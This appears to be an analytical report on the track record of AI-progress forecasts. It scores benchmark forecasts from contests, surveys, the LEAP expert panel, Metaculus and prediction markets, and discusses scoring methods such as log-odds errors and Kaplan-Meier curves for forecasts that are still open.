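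The Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

This comparison covers all 38 questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule of predicting no change does well on such questions but would have done very badly on MATH. The result is therefore weaker evidence against AI forecasters than it first seems. It does mean that using a panel's median as the centre of a band needs justification, because a trend line takes less work to produce and may be as good.

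### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast where AI would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and developed one of the benchmarks in the survey, helped analyse the answers. The survey drew 421 forecasters, mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. The group expected fast progress, with half predicting that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

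The survey covered five benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning research problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's result gets 1. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Cybench uses problems from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath consists of very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check.

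| Benchmark | Best score at the time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

Where the table has two starting scores, the second is from OpenAI's o3 model, which OpenAI announced while the survey was getting under way.

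This is a much better record than Hypermind's. Only the Cybench forecast was off by as much as 20 points. Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, and on average about 81% of these ranges contained the outcome (last column). However, only about 130 to 150 people per question gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones. The average also rests on just five outcomes, because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same result. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the coverage figure for OSWorld may be slightly out of date.

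The near-perfect FrontierMath median is less impressive than it looks because some of the forecasters' errors cancelled out. People who answered before o3 came out gave a median about 30% below the eventual score, and those who answered afterwards gave one about 10% above it. Combining the two groups put the median almost exactly on the outcome. The starting score of 24% also came from OpenAI's own tests, while the outcome came from Epoch AI's, which tend to be stricter. Epoch AI measured o3 at about 19%.

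The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Many forecasters argued that AI companies were working hard on this benchmark and that scores usually rise quickly once they start climbing. Epoch AI thought these were good arguments and found it slightly puzzling that scores hadn't got closer to 90%. Measured in log-odds, the median forecast was slightly less accurate than assuming no improvement on o3's score.

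On Cybench, some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because skill at hacking would bring unwelcome scrutiny. That is a forecast about company behaviour, which a band computed from benchmark trends alone would not allow for.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and improve itself without human control. Both levels rose to medium. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would rise from medium to high, which also happened. OpenAI removed the fourth category, persuasion,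 so that question had no answer.

The average Brier score of the three answers is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to conclude much, but accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores evidently didn't carry over to the thresholds that matter for safety policy. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

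The same forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained that figure. An out-of-date starting number in the questionnaire explains part of the miss. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

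Epoch AI found no significant difference in benchmark forecasting accuracy between respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later, though the latter scored slightly higher. AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026.

### The LEAP panel

The largest current source of forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

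In the summer of 2025 the panel forecast the best score on FrontierMath at three dates. The questionnaire gave a starting score of 19%, as measured by Epoch AI. These were the median answers, with the median 25th and 75th percentiles in brackets:

| Date | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% (23–41%) | 27% (20–35%) |
| End of 2027 | 55% (38–70%) | 38% (28–50%) |
| End of 2030 | 75% (52–93%) | 50% (36–65%) |

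In early November 2025 the best score was 29%, and the experts' forecast looked excellent. By the end of December the best score was 40.7%, barely inside the experts' range and outside the public's. As with Minerva, whether the forecast looked good or mediocre depended on a few weeks.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a score of 94% by September 2026, which exceeds the experts' 75th percentile for the end of 2030 more than four years early. Murphy and colleagues had found that only 23% of the experts put their median for 2030 at 90% or higher. The Institute can still adjust the official result if there is evidence that models had trained on the problems. Without an adjustment, the outcome for both later dates will be at least 94%.

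Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, includes his own forecast of 32% in the scoring. He describes it as a forecast for the end of 2026, but the panel didn't ask about that date. It was probably for the panel's first deadline, 1 January 2026, for which the experts' median was 31%. In that case his error was nine points, rather than the more than sixty it would be for the end of 2026.

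The brackets in the table also leave out disagreement among panel members, showing only how unsure a typical member was. Across LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation to disagreement and half to individual members' uncertainty. Including the disagreement would make the standard deviation about 1.4 times as large. Even then, a score of 94% at the end of 2027 would be well out in the upper tail of the panel's forecast.

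A second benchmark gave a similar result much sooner. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Institute notes that the final result can't be lower than this, even though the benchmark's problems change over time.

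The five years of expected progress that came in a few weeks were measured on only 15 problems, as a reader of the Institute's post pointed out. Each additional solved problem adds almost seven points, so part of any error comes from the coarseness of the scale. GPT-5.2 had solved five problems. The experts' 14% amounts to about two, so the error for 2026 was at least three problems. The previous leaders had solved only one each, but together they had already solved three different problems. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems.

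The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon can't be fully scored until the end of 2026. In April and May of that year, the panel forecast how long a task AI could complete with 80% reliability by year-end. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

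The public's forecast was therefore already too low, and the experts' forecast was almost certain to be too low as well. Todd had forecast six hours and thought in October that this was on track. If six hours is right, the experts' error will be 0.57 in natural logarithms, or about four-fifths of a doubling, for a forecast made roughly eight months ahead.

The panel did worse on the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. In August and September 2025, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of them by 2027, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow. Some forecasters who gave low probabilities cited the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award, so they may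 have been forecasting the award rather than the solution.

Todd concludes that over these 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The ranking of superforecasters below experts fits the Persuasion Tournament but not every LEAP question. The two groups gave similar forecasts for FrontierMath, and superforecasters were marginally closer on the METR time horizon. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, did well in Todd's comparison, with actual progress at 70–90% of its pace.

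Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark gains in percentage points rather than ratios, which is relevant to anyone choosing a scale. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both.

Scoring a panel this early biases the results, because a forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low as soon as a model passes it, but can't be shown to be too high until 2030. The errors already visible on questions with distant dates are therefore bound to be positive, even if half of all such forecasts eventually turn out to be too high. A fair count can include only forecasts whose dates have passed.

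### The errors on one scale

The next table converts the percentage forecasts to log-odds. Positive errors again mean faster progress than forecast, and "at least" marks a date that has not yet arrived. The table omits RE-Bench because its scores aren't percentages, and the Persuasion Tournament because its published results are probabilities.

| Forecasters | Benchmark and date | Forecast | Outcome | Error in log-odds |
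|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.94 |
| Hypermind | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% | +0.47 |
| Hypermind | Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | somewhat higher | positive |
| Hypermind | Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4% | somewhat lower | negative |
| AI Digest | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| AI Digest | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
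| AI Digest | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| AI Digest | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |
| LEAP experts | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% | +0.42 |
| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% | at least 33% | at least +1.11 |
| LEAP experts | FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | at least 94% | at least +2.55 |
| LEAP experts | FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | at least 94% | at least +1.65 |

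Nine of these forecasts have come due. Seven were too low, one of them by less than a point, and two were too high. A typical error was around half a unit, equivalent to forecasting 50% when the result was 62%. The MATH forecast was off by about four times as much, though whether the error should be counted at that size depends on a single day in June 2022.

The direction of the errors is most consistent in mathematics. Forecasts from Hypermind, the Persuasion Tournament and LEAP were all too low, and AI Digest's respondents were right overall only because the errors in their early and late answers cancelled out. The exception is Steinhardt's own forecast for 2023, whose median was slightly above the actual MATH result. In programming, forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on LiveCodeBench Pro. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was already close to the top of the scale,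 so it had little room to be too low. Adversarial CIFAR-10 is the only robustness test in the table, so we can't tell whether forecasts for such tests are generally too high.

A shorter horizon did not always make forecasts more accurate either. AI Digest's respondents forecast FrontierMath about a year ahead and were almost exactly right, while LEAP's experts forecast it only about five months ahead and were 0.42 too low. The experts had started from Epoch AI's stricter score of 19%, while most of AI Digest's respondents probably started from OpenAI's 24%. The same experts' forecasts for the end of 2027, from the same questionnaire, are already off by at least six times as much as their forecasts for the end of 2025.

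## How well have predicted dates for AI milestones held up?

Predicted dates are harder to score than predicted benchmark results because many of the events haven't happened yet. Among the dates that can be scored, the near-term ones AI researchers predicted in 2016 were about right on average, but the ones they recently predicted for a breakthrough in mathematics were decades too late. Company leaders have tended to predict dates that were slightly too early.

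### The 2016 survey

The longest series of predicted dates comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. For the first round, it contacted researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 replied (21%). Respondents estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 tasks, including folding laundry, writing Python code and producing a bestselling novel.

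*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) compares the median answers with what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023, 6.5 years after the survey. The survey defined a task as feasible if a well-funded lab could do it within a year, so Levermore used the probability for 5.5 years after the survey, which left a year for a lab to do the task.

The respondents had given only three points for each task, so he rounded each probability down to the nearest of those points. For writing good Python code, the medians were a 10% chance after 3 years and a 50% chance after 10, so he counted the chance after 5.5 years as 10%. He also used 10% for tasks that had not yet reached their 10% date.

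To work out how many tasks the experts expected AI to manage, he estimated the probabilities by eye instead of rounding them. The total came to about nine, and he judged that ten had happened:

| Probability after 5.5 years | Tasks | Expected successes | Judged met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The total was nearly right partly because errors in different areas cancelled out. The six successes in the second row include writing code, answering open-ended questions and transcribing speech. The four failures in the third row are three computer games and folding laundry. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster in text and coding than the experts expected, and more slowly in games and robotics.

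The experts' Brier score was 0.21, modestly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Giving all 32 tasks the same 29% chance (the experts' expected total divided by 32) would have scored 0.22, only slightly worse than the experts. They did have some idea of which tasks would come first, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random.

Levermore then tested whether different dates would have been more accurate. The experts would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures) if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long. He took this as weak evidence for trusting their remaining dates to within a factor of 1.5.

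But much of this contrast comes from the rounding. Drawing straight lines between the three points for each task gives 0.22 for the actual forecasts, 0.23 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones. With differences that small, 32 tasks are too few to show that the experts' dates were better than dates 50% further away.

### Judgement calls in the scoring

Levermore first published a score of 0.19, then raised it to 0.21 after discussion with readers changed his mind about two tasks. He decided that AI could explain its moves in a game but could not yet beat the best human players at StarCraft. The StarCraft change did not affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the task is met. The whole increase came from the task of explaining game moves, which had a forecast of 10%, so counting it as met raised its score from 0.01 to 0.81.

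Other judgements were just as debatable. Levermore counted transcription as met. OpenAI's speech recognition system, Whisper, was close to professional transcribers on clear English, but a reader found that it did worse than a typical person on a noisy recording. Levermore counted the high-school essay task as not met, then agreed within weeks that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot would probably pass. His 90% range for the number of tasks met was 7 to 15, which is wide for a count of past events.

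The experts in the survey were also forecasting what a lab could do if it tried, but Levermore could check only what labs had done in public. The experts gave AI a 90% chance of beating humans at the mobile game Angry Birds within six years. AI hadn't done so, probably because no major lab had made a serious attempt. This difference makes the experts look too optimistic about some tasks that labs may have lost interest in.

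No one seems to have fully rescored the forecasts since, although 2026 is a good year to do it. For 28 of the 32 tasks, the median predicted date was no more than ten years after the survey. Another group of respondents instead gave the probability of success within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their ten-year answers can now be scored for the first time.

At least one forecast would probably score very differently today. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to take 50 years to come up with and prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. This counted as an excellent forecast in 2023, because AI couldn't yet do it and the experts had given a low probability that it would by then. But by October 2026, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. If that meets the survey's description, the forecast date was about 40 years too late.

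### How the dates moved in later surveys

Revisions to forecasts also provide evidence, and we can measure them without judging whether an event has happened. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

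| Forecast | 2022 round | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that all occupations can be automated | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2060 over six years, then to 2047 in the following year. Although a revision isn't itself an error, this 13-year change means that at least one of the dates 2060 and 2047 will be wrong by at least six and a half years, whenever human-level AI arrives.

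Predicted dates for specific tasks moved much less than the date for human-level AI. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year earlier. The large revision for human-level AI therefore didn't simply reflect large revisions for these tasks.

Earlier evidence is also mixed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 that included some people from the 2016 round. Their combined date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. Several of their near-term dates moved earlier.

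Some of the disagreement comes from how the questions were asked. In the 2023 round, respondents who named the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI put it 17 years away. For those who gave probabilities for fixed years, the 50% point was 34 years away. The gap between 2047 for "every task" and 2116 for "all occupations" is harder to explain, since doing every task would seem to include doing every job. If both questions describe the same event, at least one of the dates must be wrong by at least 34 years. Grace and colleagues note that respondents may have understood the two questions differently, for example by counting physical work only in the second.

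Survey results also depend on how the answers are combined. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. For the 2016 round, Levermore cites 2056 as the median date for human-level AI, while Grace and colleagues give 2061. Anyone measuring errors from these surveys therefore needs to choose one question format and one way of combining answers in advance.

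Expert surveys can also lag behind what AI can already do. Alexander (2023) found in *Through a glass darkly* that the 2016 survey looked accurate, but that respondents in 2022 often misjudged milestones AI had already reached. One possible example is answering open-ended questions, which the 2022 respondents put about three years away but Levermore counted as met by February 2023.

The largest clear miss concerns mathematics. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. AI Impacts ran another round in December 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents as 1,580, and Todd reports that their median date was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, so the error in the 2024 forecast was about +28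 years.

The forecast had moved slightly in the wrong direction between the two rounds, though this may reflect different ways of combining the answers. In 2025, Todd himself estimated only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

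The surveys can still be useful despite these misses. Grace, who leads AI Impacts, argues in its *FAQ* that policy decisions depend on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She also says to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. An uncertainty band based on past errors would quantify how rough they are.

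### Company leaders and older predictions

Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, have mostly predicted dates that were slightly too early. Todd found that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well over the 18 months he examined. This is in effect an informal uncertainty band based on past errors, ranging from on time to a year late.

Todd's comparison covers too short a period to show how the rule should extend to longer predictions. If a leader predicts something within three years, adding up to a year gives a range of three to four years, while multiplying by up to three gives three to nine.

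Some prominent predictions have clearly failed. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions and marked four of them as misses, all because their dates came too early:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on AI making radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code by 2025
- xAI's Elon Musk on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025
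- OpenAI's Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025

The fifth, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true.

This is weak evidence about leaders in general. The site is anonymous and picks what it calls the loudest predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most. Its score also excludes six open predictions, three of which the site describes as on track.

Not all older predictions of human-level AI were optimistic. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) cites a 1973 survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie, in which most respondents thought it would take 50 years or more. They were right that it would not arrive before 2023, but because their forecast had no end date, only an earlier arrival could have proved it wrong.

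In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a collection of AI predictions going back to the 1950s. Many put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were made. According to the news site Breezyscroll, research from 2012 found that experts' long-run predictions about AI were no more accurate than the public's.

A collection like this makes forecasters look too optimistic. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was too early, and nobody could yet judge predictions of later dates, such as 2040.

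### Why early scoring can make forecasts look too slow

A list of many different milestones can produce the opposite bias, as with the LEAP panel's questions about distant dates. The problem is censoring, which means knowing only that an event has not happened yet.

Suppose forecasters in 2020 predicted the dates of ten events, labelled A to J, and we score the forecasts at the end of 2026. As before, a positive error means the event came earlier than forecast. The last column shows the eventual errors, which nobody can see in 2026.

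| Event | Forecast year | Happened by the end of 2026? | Error known in 2026 | Eventual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | Yes, in 2023 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 2023 | No | −4 or lower | −4 |
| C | 2024 | Yes, in 2023 | +1 | +1 |
| D | 2025 | Yes, in 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 2026 | No | −1 or lower | −2 |
| F | 2027 | Yes, in 2025 | +2 | +2 |
| G | 2028 | Yes, in 2024 | +4 | +4 |
| H | 2029 | No | +2 or lower | 0 |
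| I | 2030 | No | +3 or lower | +3 |
| J | 2031 | No | +4 or lower | −3 |

The eventual errors average exactly zero, so the forecasters have no bias. But only five errors are known in 2026, and they average +1.2 years. Someone who used only these would conclude that AI progresses faster than forecasters expect and would shift the next band more than a year earlier. The large negative errors are missing because the very late events have not happened yet.

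### Scoring forecasts that are still open

One solution is to score the probability that forecasters gave to each event happening by now. Suppose they gave each event a 50% chance of happening by its forecast year, plus ten percentage points for every later year and minus ten for every earlier one. The probability of happening by the end of 2026 would then be 90% for A, 50% for E and 0% for J.

The ten probabilities add up to 4.5, and five events have happened, so the forecasts show no sign of a large bias. The Brier score is 0.205. Levermore scored the 2016 survey in essentially the same way. The method uses both open and settled forecasts, but it requires probabilities as well as dates, and it doesn't show how many years wide a band should be.

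If forecasters gave only dates, we can count each overdue event as at least a certain number of years late. Five of the ten events, A to E, were due by the end of 2026. C came a year early, D came on time and A came a year late. E must be at least one year late and B at least four. The median error is therefore one year late, even though nobody knows when B and E will happen. Using only events that were already due removes the bias but wastes data, because it ignores F and G, which happened before they were due. With only five events left, the estimate misses the true median of zero by a year.

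A Kaplan-Meier curve uses all ten forecasts. Medical researchers use these curves when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They count those patients as survivors for as long as they were under observation, rather than dropping them or treating them as if they had died on the last day.

We order the forecast errors from the earliest arrivals, relative to their predicted dates, to the latest. At each error, we count the forecasts for which we can already check whether the event came that early or late, leaving out events that came even earlier relative to their forecasts. We then calculate the share of the counted events that did not happen at that point.

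We can check nine of the forecasts at four years before their predicted dates. We can't check J yet because that point falls in 2027. One of the nine events, G, came four years early, and the other eight (89%) had not happened by that point.

The next known error is two years early. We can't check H, I or J, and G has already happened, so six forecasts remain. One of these events, F, came two years early, leaving 5/6. Multiplying 8/9 by 5/6 gives 74%. The remaining steps work in the same way:

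| Error in years | Forecasts we can check | Share not happening at this point | Kaplan-Meier estimate of events still to come | Using only the five known errors | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 9 | 8/9 | 89% | 80% | 90% |
| +2 | 6 | 5/6 | 74% | 60% | 70% |
| +1 | 5 | 4/5 | 59% | 40% | 60% |
| 0 | 4 | 3/4 | 44% | 20% | 40% |
| −1 | 2 | 1/2 | 22% | 0% | 30% |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate first falls below 50% at an error of zero, which is the correct median. It stays within eight percentage points of the truth in every row, while an estimate from the five known errors alone is off by as much as 30 points. The Kaplan-Meier estimate won't always be this close on real data, especially with so few forecasts. The last step depends on only A and B.

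The curve also stops at 22%, so about a fifth of events will be more than a year late, but the data don't show how late. A forecaster setting a 90% band around a new date can estimate the early end from the curve but has to assume the late end.

More seriously, the method assumes that forecasts of distant dates have the same errors as forecasts of near ones. In the example, the chance of an event coming four years early is the same whether forecasters expected it in 2025 or 2030. Actual AI forecasts don't follow this pattern, since a task expected in three years can't be achieved 28 years early, as OpenAI's solution to the Millennium problem was. Forecasters could draw a separate curve for each range of horizons, or measure errors as the ratio of the actual wait to the forecast one, but the first would leave fewer forecasts for each curve and the second would need a further assumption.

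The 2016 survey is the obvious place to try the method on real AI forecasts. A Kaplan-Meier curve requires the year AI first managed each task, but Levermore's table shows only whether it had done so by February 2023. Someone would have to date each success among the 32 tasks, which would raise the same disputes over StarCraft and transcription.

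## How well calibrated are forecasting platforms and prediction markets on AI?

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets keep better records than expert surveys do, because each question has a written rule for deciding the answer and the site stores past forecasts. On the platform Metaculus, forecasts about AI up to 2023 were more accurate than uninformed guesses but underestimated benchmark scores. Prediction markets are well calibrated on average, but almost all the evidence comes from subjects other than AI.

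### Averages and prices

Metaculus combines people's forecasts into a Community Prediction, which is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that the site is not a prediction market. Forecasters don't bet against each other, and a scoring rule gives them a reason to enter the probabilities they believe.

On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When a contract costs 70 cents, someone who thinks the event is 80% likely expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, and buying pushes the price up. People read the price as the market's estimate of the event's probability.

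One very confident forecaster can hardly move a median forecast, but one very confident trader with enough money can move a prediction market's price. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found that the largest 0.15% of trades on Kalshi made up about 15% of the contracts traded.

### Metaculus's own scores

In 2023 Metaculus scored all its AI questions that had known answers, 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numeric ones. Besides the Community Prediction, it scored the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with good records and then makes the combined forecast more confident. Lower scores are better:

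| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 numeric questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Always 50%, or an even spread over the range | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus published the analysis in reply to critics. A March 2023 analysis had found a Brier score of 0.237 on a smaller set of AI questions, and the platform's performance had been called "near chance". Metaculus answered that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score this badly on uncertain events. It simulated outcomes for the 64 questions, treating each Community Prediction as the true probability. The simulated score was worse than the actual score of 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the actual score is compatible with perfect calibration.

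This is a good defence of the platform's calibration, but good calibration doesn't show that forecasts beat chance. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) points out that a market giving every sports team a 50% chance of winning would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone predict the winner. The comparison with 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, is therefore more relevant. The Community Prediction's score was 17% lower, so the crowd knew something, but 64 questions are too few to show precisely how much.

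The numeric questions provide stronger evidence. The Community Prediction's CRPS was 44% lower than that of a forecast spread evenly across each question's range, and when Metaculus resampled the questions, chance produced a gap that large less than 0.1% of the time. However, an even spread is easy to beat if the question's author chose a very wide range. A forecast that extended the existing trend would have been harder to beat.

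In the discussion of the results, Metaculus added that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on the numeric questions where it did worst. CRPS only partly reflects this overconfidence, because on Metaculus's rescaled questions it can't exceed 1, however narrow the range around a wrong answer. The logarithmic score, which depends only on how much probability the forecast put at the actual outcome, has no such limit. The Metaculus Prediction did clearly worse than the Community Prediction by that score on numeric questions, because it made overconfident forecasts even more confident. The same adjustment seems to have helped on yes-or-no questions.

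Neither figure can directly set the width of a band. Metaculus averaged scores over the whole time each question was open, including the last days, when the answer may have been nearly obvious, but a band for next year needs the errors of forecasts made a year ahead. Besides AI capabilities, the questions covered funding, legislation, company strategy and the popularity of research fields.

### The Open Philanthropy tournament

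Data from a tournament with prize money come closer to what forecasters need to set an uncertainty band. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. Open Philanthropy's analyst scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed, so information that arrived after that couldn't improve the score.

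For each question, the analyst recorded the outcome's percentile in the forecast distribution, with a high percentile meaning faster progress than expected. If forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. A standard test across all the questions found no departure from an even spread.

The picture changed when the analyst split the questions by subject:

| Subject | Direction of the errors |
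|---|---|
| Best scores on machine-learning benchmarks | Progress faster than forecast |
| Computing power, such as chip performance per dollar | Slower than forecast |
| Number of new papers in a research field | Slower than forecast |
| Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies | Slightly slower, but compatible with no bias |

So the errors on benchmarks and computing power partly cancelled out, much as errors on text and robotics did in the 2016 expert survey. The benchmark result agrees with most of the contest forecasts. The other rows are weaker evidence about AI, because the computing questions included the world's largest supercomputers, many of which mainly run physics simulations, and because counts of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines.

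The test on the pooled questions was also not very sensitive. It measures the largest gap between the actual and expected share of outcomes below any percentile, and with 69 outcomes it detects only gaps of about 16 percentage points or more. A quarter of the outcomes could fall below the forecasts' 10th percentile without the test detecting it. Something like this may have happened, because when forecasts were too high, outcomes fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, outcomes would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

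The largest surprises concerned computing power, economic indicators and benchmarks for text and images. The analyst found no common cause and didn't think they were near misses, as when a record-breaking paper appears the day before the deadline. The result of the MATH contest, by contrast, depended on a single day.

About 70% of the AI forecasts did better than an even spread over the question's range. That isn't necessarily a poor result, since a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two-thirds of the time. The average logarithmic score is more worrying, at 0.70 compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on Metaculus (higher is better, and zero matches an even spread). The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual for the site.

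Neither the forecast horizon nor the number of forecasters had a clear effect on the score. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and adding people beyond 25 may help very little. The score measures a forecast relative to its question's range, so if question writers choose wider ranges for distant dates, errors can grow with the horizon while the score stays the same. A two-year band may therefore still need to be wider than a six-month one.

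Both of these analyses are dated, since most of the questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT. The newer scores come from surveys and panels, such as the 2025 survey that Epoch AI helped analyse. Those forecasters were better calibrated on benchmarks, but they were different people answering different questions, so we can't conclude that Metaculus has improved.

### A million contracts

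Prediction markets have a much longer record. Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University collected 1,014,122 forecasts with known outcomes from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and the play-money market Manifold. Their preprint, *The knowability of the future*, found that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. The data cover twelve subjects and horizons from hours to years.

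The study appeared in PNAS in October 2026. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes the published abstract, which emphasizes systematic over- and underestimation in important areas more than the preprint does. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms overestimated the chances of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the chances of events connected with elections. Forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate later mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen.

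If the technology result held for AI, forecasters would have expected too much progress, the opposite of what happened with benchmarks. But the coverage of the study gives no separate figure for AI, and "technology" can include many things besides AI capabilities.

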